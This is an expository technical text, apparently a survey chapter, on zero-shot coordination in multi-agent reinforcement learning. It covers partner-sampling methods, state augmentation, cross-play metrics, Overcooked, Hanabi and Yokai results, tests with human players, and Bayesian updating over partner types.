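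A partner's influence on training depends on how much the return improves when the agent changes its behaviour. High returns alone do not increase that influence, because adding a constant to every return with that partner leaves the expected gradient unchanged. More of the agent's improvements lead to delivered soups with a competent cook than with a clumsy one, so the competent cook will often have more influence.

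The proposed remedy is to rank the partners from easiest (1) to hardest (n) and draw partner i with probability

p(i) = rankᵢ^β / Σⱼ rankⱼ^β

Zhao and colleagues rank partners by the reciprocal of the agent's average return with them and set β to 3. In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply the same formula to groups of partners. They explain that β = 0 gives uniform sampling, while a very large β always selects the group with the worst score.

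We can apply the formula to Bob's ten Alices, ranking them directly by return because reciprocals would misplace a partner who yields −10. As long as Bob assumes A, the B partner is the hardest, and her share of the games rises from 10% to 10³ / (1³ + 2³ + … + 10³) = 33%. In the version with several rounds, the gain from learning to switch rises from 2 to 6.6 points a round. In the single-round game, always assuming A still earns 3.4 in the reweighted training, so Bob's best policy does not change. It would change only if B's share exceeded one half, which requires a β of about 6. Bob would then read the lamp by B's code and fail with the nine others.

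Zhao and colleagues support the method with a lemma. If training always picks the hardest partner and converges, then under some smoothness assumptions it reaches a local maximum of the agent's worst score across the pool. Uniform sampling has no such guarantee. They extend the result to people who behave similarly to a partner in the pool. If the agent scores at least C with every partner, and a person's action probabilities always differ from one partner's by a proportion of less than ε, the agent will score more than C(1 − ε)ᵀ with that person in a game of T steps. In an Overcooked episode of 400 steps, even an ε of 1% reduces the guaranteed score to under 2% of C, so the bound is of little use for predicting how well the agent will play with real people.

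The experimental support comes from an ablation, in which Zhao and colleagues removed prioritised sampling by setting β to 0 during training. They tested the agents in the five Overcooked kitchens with a program that imitates human players. They report that the best performance required both prioritised sampling and the bonus they used to make the pool diverse. This suggests that the sampling helps, but the test measured average reward with one program, not the agent's score with its most difficult partners.

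*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable comparison. Kang, Lee and colleagues trained ten seeds of each of several methods and paired seeds of the same method. In four kitchens, agents trained by Zhao and colleagues' method did better in cross-play than plain self-play agents but worse than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which samples uniformly from a pool of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 83 to Fictitious Co-Play's 107 in Counter Circuit, and 43 to its 140 in Forced Coordination. The methods also build their pools differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

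Ranking partners by score has a further weakness, which is that a partner may be hard to score with because it is incompetent. The final pool in Zhao and colleagues' experiments contained an early, a middle and a late version of each of five agents. If the five early versions were the hardest to score with, they would take up 79% of the training games at β = 3. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, point out that an incompetent partner yields low returns whatever the agent does, so the agent learns little from it about working with competent ones. They use *cooperative regret* instead:

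regret = (return of the partner's best response) − (return of the agent)

Regret is low with a partner that no agent can score well with, and high with a competent partner that the agent misreads. The drawback is that measuring regret requires training an approximate best response to each partner.

#### The same partners, sampled differently

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) kept the pool fixed and changed only how often each pairing appeared. It used a cooking game in which each player sees only nearby areas. Ten policies served as training partners, and the study held out another ten, trained the same way from a different seed, for testing. Within each set, the policies differed in how much weight they gave to other players' rewards and to penalties. Some agents trained on a uniform mixture of pairings. For others, an adversary kept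 shifting the mixture towards pairings with either the lowest scores or the highest regret. The table gives average and worst scores over two kitchens and three seeds.

| Training mixture | Training partners: average | Training partners: worst | New partners: average | New partners: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |
| Uniform | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Towards high regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
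| Towards low scores | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |

Shifting the mixture towards low scores raised the average with new partners by 30% and nearly doubled the worst score, using the same pool of partners. This is good evidence that agents trained with uniform sampling could have learned more from that pool. But the agents trained on the shifted mixture also had the higher average with the *training* partners, which uniform sampling is meant to maximise, so the uniform agents had evidently not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture acted as a curriculum and sped up training, so the gain may come as much from faster learning as from better priorities.

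Even with reweighting, the best agents' worst score fell from 225 with training partners to 66 with held-out partners. The held-out partners may have been somewhat harder to score with, since an agent acting at random also averaged less with them (32 against 43), but that drop is much smaller.

Emphasising the worst case can itself make training samples imbalanced. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the adversary came to rely on an opponent that always defects. The agent trained against this mixture of opponents had no experience of cooperation and, in the researchers' reading, had not learned how to respond when an opponent offered it. In the cooking game, the researchers drew 5% of pairings at random to keep estimating the agent's score in every pairing.

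### Situations that joint play rarely reaches

Even a balanced pool of partners can leave most of a game unexplored. In Overcooked, two cooks who always use the same pot get no practice with other pots. Zhao and colleagues describe how such an agent then waits for its human partner to deliver soup from the usual pot while the person is filling a different one. Gessler and colleagues played with publicly available Overcooked agents and found that leaving plates on several counters could stop the agents from making progress. Some stood in a corner and others repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they had all the skills needed to make another soup.

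In the Button Game, an Alice who has settled on one of N buttons for each animal lights only two of the 2N bulbs, so Bob learns to read only those two. If he is then paired with another Alice who chose her buttons independently, the chance that she lights a bulb he knows is 1/N. If he guesses at random whenever the bulb is new to him, the pair average 10/N points, or 1 point out of 10 when there are ten buttons.

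Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. *Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, studies this shift in belief models, which are networks that estimate a player's hidden cards from the game so far. It builds on off-belief learning, a method that trains policies in levels, where each policy interprets past moves as if the policy one level below had made them. The belief model for the lower policy is trained on games that this policy plays with itself, but is then used on games that the higher policy plays.

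The mismatch is largest at the first level, where the lower policy acts at random. In Hanabi, random players score close to zero and soon lose all their lives. The policy that trains with their belief model eventually scores about 20, so it plays long games with tall stacks, which are rare in the belief model's training data.

Training the belief model on the higher policy's games would not fix this, because it would then learn what *that* policy's moves mean. The aim is to keep the meaning of moves under the target policy π_T, but to measure errors in the situations that another policy, π_b, reaches:

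minimise the average of L( B̂(· | τⁱ), B_{π_T}(· | τⁱ) ) over histories τⁱ from games played by π_b

Here L measures the error, B̂ is the belief model, and B_{π_T} is the correct belief if everyone had followed π_T. Cui and colleagues approximate this with a method they call off-team belief learning:

1. Play a real game with π_b, so that the histories resemble those the model will meet in use.
2. At each step, take one player's view and ask the current belief model for a hidden state that would fit it.
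3. From that imagined state, play one move with π_T.
4. Train the belief model on the imagined result, then continue the real game with π_b.

Half of the games that the belief model trained on used this procedure, and half were ordinary games of the target policy.

For the main test, the researchers gave Hanabi teams two lives instead of three, which made games differ more between weak and strong policies. In one condition, they also removed a check that normally rejects impossible hands, such as one with a red card in a position the players know is not red. Without the check, such hands corrupted the training input. In this condition, the ordinary belief model's share of steps with a possible hand fell to about 83%, while the new procedure kept it above 99.5%.

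| Cross-play score in two-life Hanabi | Ordinary belief model | Off-team belief learning |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, with the check | 20.17 | 21.05 |
| Level 3, with the check | 23.05 | 23.76 |
| Level 1, without the check | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| Level 3, without the check | 22.53 | 23.83 |

Unfamiliar situations thus hurt performance, though mostly in a setting designed to reveal the effect. In the ordinary three-life game, Cui and colleagues tested a second method that applies the same idea to the policy. One player follows the policy in training and the other follows a different policy, while the belief model still treats every past move as the target policy's. This exposes the learner to new situations without teaching it the other policy's conventions. Combined with a more broadly trained belief model, the method raised the cross-play score at the fifth level from 23.99 to 24.30.

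The results with very different partners were less encouraging. Ordinary off-belief agents scored 23.66 with one another, but only 14.47 with the program Rank Bot and 16.19 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. The researchers trained new agents using 3,200 recorded games from one of the two bots. Scores rose to 15.66 with Rank Bot and 16.64 with Clone Bot, but both gains were smaller than two standard errors. Taken at face value, the gains recover 13% and 6% of the points lost with these partners. These figures may somewhat understate the recovery, because perhaps no agent could score 23.66 with either bot.

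The number of games in which the trained agent itself played the card that cost the team its last life improved more clearly, falling by 25% with Rank Bot and 29% with Clone Bot. But even before the extra training, the agent caused only 23% of these losses with Rank Bot, and the bot caused the rest. If the bot had misread the agent's hints, showing the agent more situations could not correct the bot's beliefs.

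### Unvisited states or clashing conventions?

Gessler and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two causes of failure. They trained ten Overcooked agents in self-play, but at intervals they had every pair play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, starting its games from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times and gave the agents the same total amount of training as an ordinary self-play group. Because different agents never learned together, they could not agree on conventions, but they could practise in the situations that their mismatched habits had produced.

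In three kitchens of the original Overcooked, this *state augmentation* recovered 78% to 90% of the original difference between self-play and cross-play. Cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from poor state coverage, which makes the game unsuitable as a test of coordination.

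That conclusion is broadly convincing, with two reservations. Self-play scores also rose, so a 71-point difference remained in Coordination Ring. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents later used in the test. The experiment therefore shows how much agents gain from practising in the situations their test partners create, but an agent about to meet a stranger cannot collect those situations in advance.

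#### A game where coverage is not enough

OvercookedV2 is Gessler and colleagues' attempt at a better test. Each cook sees only the cells within a set distance. The kitchen stocks several ingredients, and an indicator that only one cook can see shows which recipe to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one can cost 20. The recipe is chosen at random, and starting positions can be random too. This matters because in a fully predictable game the cooks could learn a fixed sequence of moves and ignore what they see. The main tests use three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

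- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small penalty. The alternative is a private signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on a counter. This is Cat and Dog in a kitchen, with the button in place of removing the wall.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out a code during the game.
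- In Demo Cook, they have neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can still show the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot.

The table shows the results for ten seeds per method. Other-Play trains agents under random relabellings of the ingredients, so they cannot settle on a code that depends on particular labels.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with own partner | Self-play agents in cross-play | State augmentation in cross-play | Other-Play in cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play |
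|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

State augmentation recovered 56% of the loss in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. In the other five kitchens, it recovered at most 18%. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the score rose by 38 points but only to −17, which is worse than delivering nothing. Recordings of the games show that the score stayed negative because self-play agents signalled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and partners from other runs either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

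Demo Cook Simple probably responded best because an ingredient in the pot is direct evidence of the recipe, much as the bulb's number is evidence of the animal in the Button Game, so the agent only needs enough practice to use it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because state augmentation added only 20 points in Demo Cook Wide, which relies on the same kind of evidence.

State augmentation may be an incomplete test of sampling in this game because it saves positions but not the moves that led to them, so an agent that starts from a saved state has not seen its partner's earlier signals. Training on full histories, as Cui and colleagues do, might achieve more. But it could not solve the basic problem in Grounded Coordination. As in Cat and Dog, Bob sees both signals about equally often in training and still misreads an Alice who uses the other code.

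Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with positive cross-play scores in all six kitchens, but its agents scored only 22 to 95 with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues note that their pool was relatively small and that a larger one might help. Chirra and colleagues have since reported higher cross-play scores in all six kitchens for agents that write their policies as code.

### What reweighting cannot supply

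A game can easily have more possible conventions than a pool has partners. Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. If ten policies each chose an assignment independently and at random, they would cover about eight of the 24 on average. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but 77 in cross-play, with partners from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score to 236, and Zhao and colleagues' method raised it to 128. A different way of generating partners raised it to 957, so high cross-play scores were possible in this game.

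Adding variety does not always help, however. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a pool of training partners for Overcooked that was more behaviourally diverse than the others they compared, but agents trained with it cooperated worse with new partners. A pool can be diverse in ways that have little to do with the partners an agent will meet.

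An agent that has to act before it has any evidence about its partner, like Alice in Cat and Dog, can still fail after training with a complete and perfectly balanced pool. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, two agents each pick up one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If the agent takes the first object with probability x, it fails with the first partner with probability x and with the second partner with probability 1 − x, so the two failure rates always add up to 1. Changing how often each partner appears in training can change x, but this only shifts failures from one partner to the other. If the game had a second round, the agent could see which object its partner took in the first round and choose the other one.

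## How much cooperation is lost with an unfamiliar partner, and why?

The OvercookedV2 results compare agents' scores with their own partners and with partners from other seeds. This is the usual way to measure lost cooperation, but the measured loss depends heavily on which partners researchers choose and what they count as full cooperation.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose researchers train S joint policies with one algorithm and S random seeds. They seat the first player from every run with the second player from every run and enter the average rewards in an S × S grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores:

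SP = (1 / S) × Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²)

XP = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

Here πᵢ¹ is the first player from run i. The second sum includes each pair of runs in both seatings, so XP is the earlier two-run formula averaged over all pairs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes SP − XP as the usual test of whether policies are compatible. A small difference is not enough, though, because agents that all fail in the same way show no difference.

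The self-play score shows whether a pair has learned the game, but not how well either agent would play with other partners. Inter-seed cross-play tests agents with other partners, but those partners share the agent's code, network design and settings. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the measure in their Other-Play paper, described it as a proxy that is easy to compute and used a harder version. They trained twelve Hanabi agents by ordinary self-play, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with one another.

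A cross-play average can also be unreliable. Wolski and colleagues found that scores tend to cluster around several values, so a small set of seeds can miss a cluster. In one of their sets of eight seeds, three agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of them appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so the pairs' scores are far from independent.

Cross-play between different algorithms pairs less similar partners, but the result depends on which algorithms the researchers include. Chirra and colleagues object that a varied set of held-out partners may not resemble the partners an agent will meet in practice. Tests with people come closest to those partners, but they are expensive, and people adjust to the agent as they play. Programs that imitate people are cheaper and give repeatable results, but they resemble only the people whose games they learned from.

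All these comparisons have another difficulty, which is that a weak partner lowers the score whatever the agent does. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained an extra agent directly with the program they used to stand in for a human, and treated its score as the "gold standard". It was lower than the scores self-play agents got with themselves. The loss due to unfamiliarity is the distance from this standard, not from the self-play score:

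loss = J(best response to the partner, partner) − J(agent, partner)

Most papers report only the self-play score minus the cross-play score (SP − XP), because the other calculation requires training a new agent for each test partner. SP − XP is a reasonable measure of the loss between agents trained from different random seeds, since they are about equally skilled. It can exaggerate the loss with human partners, who may be less skilled.

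### Hanabi, then and now

The best-known example of the loss comes from thirteen Hanabi policies that Muglich and colleagues downloaded in 2022. All were trained with the same self-play method, the simplified action decoder, and differed only in their random seeds. Out of 25 points, they averaged 23.97 (standard error 0.04) with their own partners and 6.26 (standard error 1.51) in cross-play, where they were paired with each other. This is a loss of 74%.

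Inter-seed cross-play in two-player Hanabi is now almost perfect, thanks to the stronger entropy bonus described earlier. Forkel and colleagues also tested larger teams, where ordinary self-play agents did much worse:

| Players | Weak bonus: own partners | Weak bonus: cross-play | Strong bonus: own partners | Strong bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
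| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the weak bonus, four-player teams lost almost all their points in cross-play, although their self-play scores were as high as those of two-player teams. Misread signals could explain this, because a larger team has more players who can misread each signal. With the strong bonus, the only sizeable gap was in the five-player game, and a different network design reduced it to 0.14 points. Some decks make a score of 25 impossible, so a new method has little room to show an improvement on this test.

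### Yokai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a replacement test based on the card game Yokai. Players must group a shared layout of face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours and goes on top of a face-down card, which nobody can then move or inspect. Unlike in Hanabi, a hint here may be ambiguous or false.

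Players see which cards their partner inspects but not the colours. Suppose Alice knows one card is blue. Bob looks at that card and one other, then moves the blue card next to the other one. Alice can infer that the second card is also blue if Bob moves cards to group colours. If he had some other reason for the move, her inference is wrong.

A player can end the game instead of taking a turn, and the team wins if every colour then forms one connected group. Each hint card still face down adds 5 points to a win, so in the two-player game with nine cards and four hints, a win is worth up to 20 points. A team that correctly uses all its hints and never ends early gets only 4. Waiting for certainty therefore gives up most of the reward, but the team loses the reward if a player ends the game before the colours are grouped.

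The table shows results from 12 seeds per method in the two-player, nine-card game. Once an agent had seen a card, the researchers kept it visible to that agent so that forgetting could not explain the failures.

| Training method | Score: own partner | Score: cross-play | Ended early: own partner | Ended early: cross-play | Won when ending early: own partner | Won when ending early: cross-play |
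|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Strong entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | 96% | 68% | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 90% | 75% | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 87% | 66% | 89% | 78% |

Self-play agents played more cautiously with unfamiliar partners, ending the game early much less often, but they were still not cautious enough, because half of their early endings lost the game. Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, more than any of these methods scored in cross-play, even though the people had to remember the cards. Coding agents have since beaten all these cross-play scores.

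The methods also ranked differently in the two games. In Hanabi, the strong entropy bonus beat off-belief learning and Other-Play came third, but in Yokai, Other-Play came first. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap in Yokai only with a bonus so strong that the agents no longer learned to play properly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports a similar problem in two other games. In its Card Alignment Game, the gap stayed open even at a weight of 100,000, and in OvercookedV2 it closed only after self-play scores had fallen substantially.

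The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a poor measure on its own. In the three-player version, agents trained with a strong bonus scored 0.9 in both settings because they all ended the game on the first turn. Ordinary self-play agents scored 7.8 with their own partners but 0.2 in cross-play. With four players, no method scored above 0.7 even in self-play, so we can learn little from those results about unfamiliar partners.

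Wolski and colleagues used Yokai to check whether changing only the seed is too easy a test. They made 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the number of network layers and how the learning rate changed over time, and trained each with eight seeds. They kept the 11 versions that scored at least 5 in self-play. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between different versions. The small difference is encouraging for inter-seed tests of Other-Play, but one team wrote all the versions, and versions written by separate teams from a published description might differ in more ways.

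### One hint, move by move

Hu and colleagues recorded how their Hanabi agents responded to each kind of hint. One agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card". The rest of this example reconstructs, with made-up probabilities, what could happen if the two played together. It calls them Alice and Bob, and ignores what the hint literally tells Bob about colours.

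1. Alice sees that Bob's first card is useless. If he discards it, the team gets back a hint token, so she spends one token to give the hint.
2. Bob reads the hint by his own convention. Say the chance that his second card is playable was 30% beforehand, and that his training partner gave this hint for 60% of playable second cards and 2% of others. Bayes' rule gives 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 93%. But Alice's hint had nothing to do with that card, so the true chance is still 30%.
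3. Bob plays the card. He acts as though the risk of losing a life were 7%, when it is really 70%. The useless card stays in his hand, and the token does not come back.
4. Alice now has to interpret Bob's move. Her training partner would have discarded, so under her assumptions Bob's move has a probability close to zero. She may have learned to treat a refusal to follow a hint as an urgent signal about her own cards, in which case she might play a card that does not fit.
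5. The team now has fewer lives and tokens than either player is used to at this stage. Neither network has had much practice in such positions, so its next move may not follow any convention.

Cooperation can fail here for three separate reasons. First, a player can misread their partner, as Bob does in step 2 and Alice does in step 4. Second, a player can be misread. Alice could not have prevented this by interpreting Bob better, because she needed to give a clearer hint. Third, by step 5, the players may behave erratically simply because the position is unfamiliar, and practice in such positions could help even if their conventions still clashed.

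The errors can also compound, because Alice still sees a useless card in Bob's hand and may repeat the hint. If each new second card has the same 30% chance of being playable, the team has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of losing all three lives, and the game, after three such hints.

### Playing with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues ran an early test with people in Overcooked, pairing each of 60 online recruits with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. Some agents had trained in self-play, some in a population of other agents, and some with a program that imitated human players. The last kind scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the others in two.

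The self-play agents' mistakes resembled those in the Hanabi example. In Coordination Ring, they expected everyone to circulate in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, so people learned to keep it clear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that because people adjusted in these ways, the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. If so, a score with people partly measures how well people work around an agent's narrow expectations.

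In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. They had chosen the self-play bot partly for its cross-play, where it scored a respectable 20.99 with partners trained from different seeds. With people it averaged 9.15, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 with people, and the team lost all its lives in 45% of games. These averages include points from lost games. If those games had counted as zero, the self-play bot would have averaged at most 3.75.

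Newer Hanabi tests mostly use programs that imitate people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained such programs on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They first trained networks to copy the players' moves, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the copied style. The two-player programs predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen and gave hints about as often as people did. Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these programs but cannot download the programs to train with.

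A self-play agent averaged 10.16 with the two-player programs. An agent trained with an imitation of the same website's players, built from the full set of games, averaged 22.59. So at least 12 points of the self-play agent's shortfall came from its own play, not its partners' limitations. The averages combine good games with disastrous ones. The Other-Play agent had a median of 19 but a mean of only 13.91, as one would expect if many games went well and a large minority ended at or near zero.

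Chirra and colleagues compared inter-seed scores with scores from games with human-like partners. These partners were the AH2AC2 programs and the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that follows conventions popular on the same website.

| Training method | Own partner | Other seeds | AH2AC2 programs | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
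| Strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, original level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, newer level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The strong entropy bonus added almost nine points in inter-seed cross-play but did not raise scores with the AH2AC2 programs. The original off-belief agents had the lowest inter-seed score of the three improved methods but did best with those programs. Training can make every seed play the same way, yet differently from how people play. All four methods did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.

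The human-like programs are also limited because they learned from players who follow shared written conventions, so a casual player might be better matched with a different agent. Dizdarević and colleagues leave it to future work to test directly how well people play with the programs.

In Overcooked, some recent evidence supports using tests without human players. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods in cross-play, with imitation programs, and with 73 people, and the same method came first in all three tests. The people also rated its agent more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. But the human test did not include an ordinary self-play agent trained in a single kitchen, so it does not show how much cooperation such an agent would lose when paired with people.

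### Wrong beliefs or fragile networks?

As in the Button Game, a network can fail simply because a position is unfamiliar. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this could explain their results. Their imitation program acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of positions, and that alone might account for the benefit.

They had some evidence against this from a planning program with no trained network. It computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It could plan from any position, so unfamiliar positions were not a problem. It still did badly when paired with a program that stood in for a human, partly because it assumed its partner would move efficiently and the partner was much slower. A similar planner given an exact model of this partner did far better,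 but with an inaccurate model it could get stuck in loops. The researchers could run these tests in only two kitchens, but the results are good evidence that wrong expectations about a partner do harm even without a fragile network.

Policies also fail because they are fragile. In the three-player AH2AC2 work, networks that only copied human moves scored zero in about 71% of games with copies of themselves, where conventions could not clash. Reinforcement learning in the same style of play reduced this to 0.27%. In the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues found that practice in unfamiliar positions recovered most of the cross-play loss.

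Checking how well an agent predicts its partner might help separate the two explanations. Carroll and colleagues used each agent's policy as a prediction of what people would do, and self-play agents predicted badly. Dizdarević and colleagues ran a similar test on recorded Hanabi games, measuring error by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The self-play agent scored 12.60, while giving each of a player's 20 possible moves the same probability would score about 3. The agent's policy was therefore a very confident and usually wrong prediction of human play.

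However, this test measures what an agent would do in the person's place, which may differ from what it expects the person to do. In the same comparison, an agent trained as the best response to an imitation of human players had a prediction error of 10.82 but scored 19.41 with the human-like programs. An agent that copied people had the lowest prediction error of all the methods tested, 0.86, but scored 2.12.

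The hint records from the Other-Play paper are stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues collected each agent's responses during games with its own partner, in positions it knew well. Even in these games, the agents attached different meanings to the same hint, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the disagreement. Cui and colleagues' tests, described earlier, also suggest that unfamiliar positions explain little of the loss, since practice in positions reached with the two Hanabi bots recovered little of it.

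In Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained linear probes to read card colours from each agent's memory during self-play, then applied the same probes during cross-play. Accuracy fell for every method. This would be consistent with agents forming worse beliefs about the cards when playing with unfamiliar partners. But a fragile network might also store correct information in a slightly different form in unfamiliar positions, and a probe trained on self-play would then miss it.

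*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring to test whether people follow a variety of conventions. It also examined whether its best agent did well because it had found one human-like convention or because it had covered a wider range of observations. In moments when the right move depended on the convention in use, the self-play convention worked well about half the time, and the rest called for knowledge of other conventions. This counts against the idea that one human-like convention was enough, but it does not separate the benefit of knowing more conventions from that of having practised in more positions.

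Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of new places and new partners in a simpler game, in which two agents must both reach and stay on one of two goals. They trained agents in self-play with the goals in many different positions. These agents coped well with goal positions they had never seen, as long as they kept their usual partner. Their scores dropped with a new partner because the two had learned different ways of choosing a goal.

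## Can an agent correct a wrong prior while it plays?

An agent that misreads its partner often sees the result. When Bob names the wrong animal, the pair lose 10 points, and if they play again, he has a reason to doubt his reading of the light. How quickly he corrects that reading depends on how much probability his prior gave to his actual partner.

### Updating over partner types

After watching its partner take actions a₁ to aₜ, an agent with a list of partner types gives type k the probability

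P(k | history) ∝ P(k) × π_k(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_k(aₜ | hₜ)

Here P(k) is the prior probability of type k, and π_k is that type's policy. With only two types, odds are easier to work with. Each observed action multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the action's probability under one type divided by its probability under the other.

For example, suppose an agent initially gives its partner's true type a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. If each action it sees is four times as likely under the true type as under any other, five actions multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, making them 1,024 to 999, or just better than even.

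| Prior probability of the true type | After 1 observation | After 3 | After 5 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 98.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 88% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 6% | 50.6% | 98.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A type that starts at zero stays there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Otherwise, the number of observations needed to reach even odds is

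n = ln(prior odds against the true type) / ln(likelihood ratio)

Because of the logarithm, an agent can correct even a very small prior if the evidence is strong. A type that starts at one in a million needs ten of these observations, only twice as many as a type that starts at one in a thousand. Weak evidence is a bigger problem. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the type that starts at one in a thousand needs 73 observations. With a ratio of 1, it never gains probability, as happens when Bob sees the light but never the animal.

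The agent also loses reward while it learns. Suppose Cat and Dog has no wall and no options to quit, and Bob sees the animal after each round. Alice follows convention B in 80% of rounds and does the opposite in the rest. Bob starts with odds of 1 to 999 that she is this type rather than one that follows convention A in 80% of rounds. Each round that fits B multiplies those odds by 4, and each round that doesn't divides them by 4. Bob therefore needs about 8.3 rounds on average to reach even odds, compared with five if every round fitted B. Until then, he averages −6 a round when he could have averaged 6, so the pair loses about 100 points.

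Bob can keep playing Cat and Dog while he gathers evidence, but a Hanabi player who learns from misplayed cards may lose the game before gathering five pieces of evidence.

### When the right type is missing from the list

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends a 1993 theorem by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer to show when updating works. The agent's predictions of future play eventually become correct if the partner keeps one type throughout, the agent's list includes that type, and every type on the list starts with a positive probability.

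An agent can predict its partner's actions correctly without identifying the partner's type. In one of their examples, a partner cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent defects, the partner switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is the first type and 0.5 if it is the second. An agent that always cooperates predicts both types perfectly but never learns which one it has. If it defects once and the partner retaliates, the odds in favour of the second type rise only fivefold, and the partner never cooperates again.

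Bayesian updating can fail when a partner changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner switches between them. Once the agent has seen both actions, both types have a likelihood of zero and the posterior is undefined. Adding the likelihoods instead of multiplying them avoids this but causes other errors. If a partner always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, adding gives the correct type a probability of only two thirds however long the game lasts, whereas multiplying would make that probability converge to one.

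The list may also be wrong. In an example from *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019), a partner alternates between left and right. The agent considers only two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts about half of the partner's moves. Under strict Bayesian updating, the partner's first move eliminates one type and the third eliminates the other.

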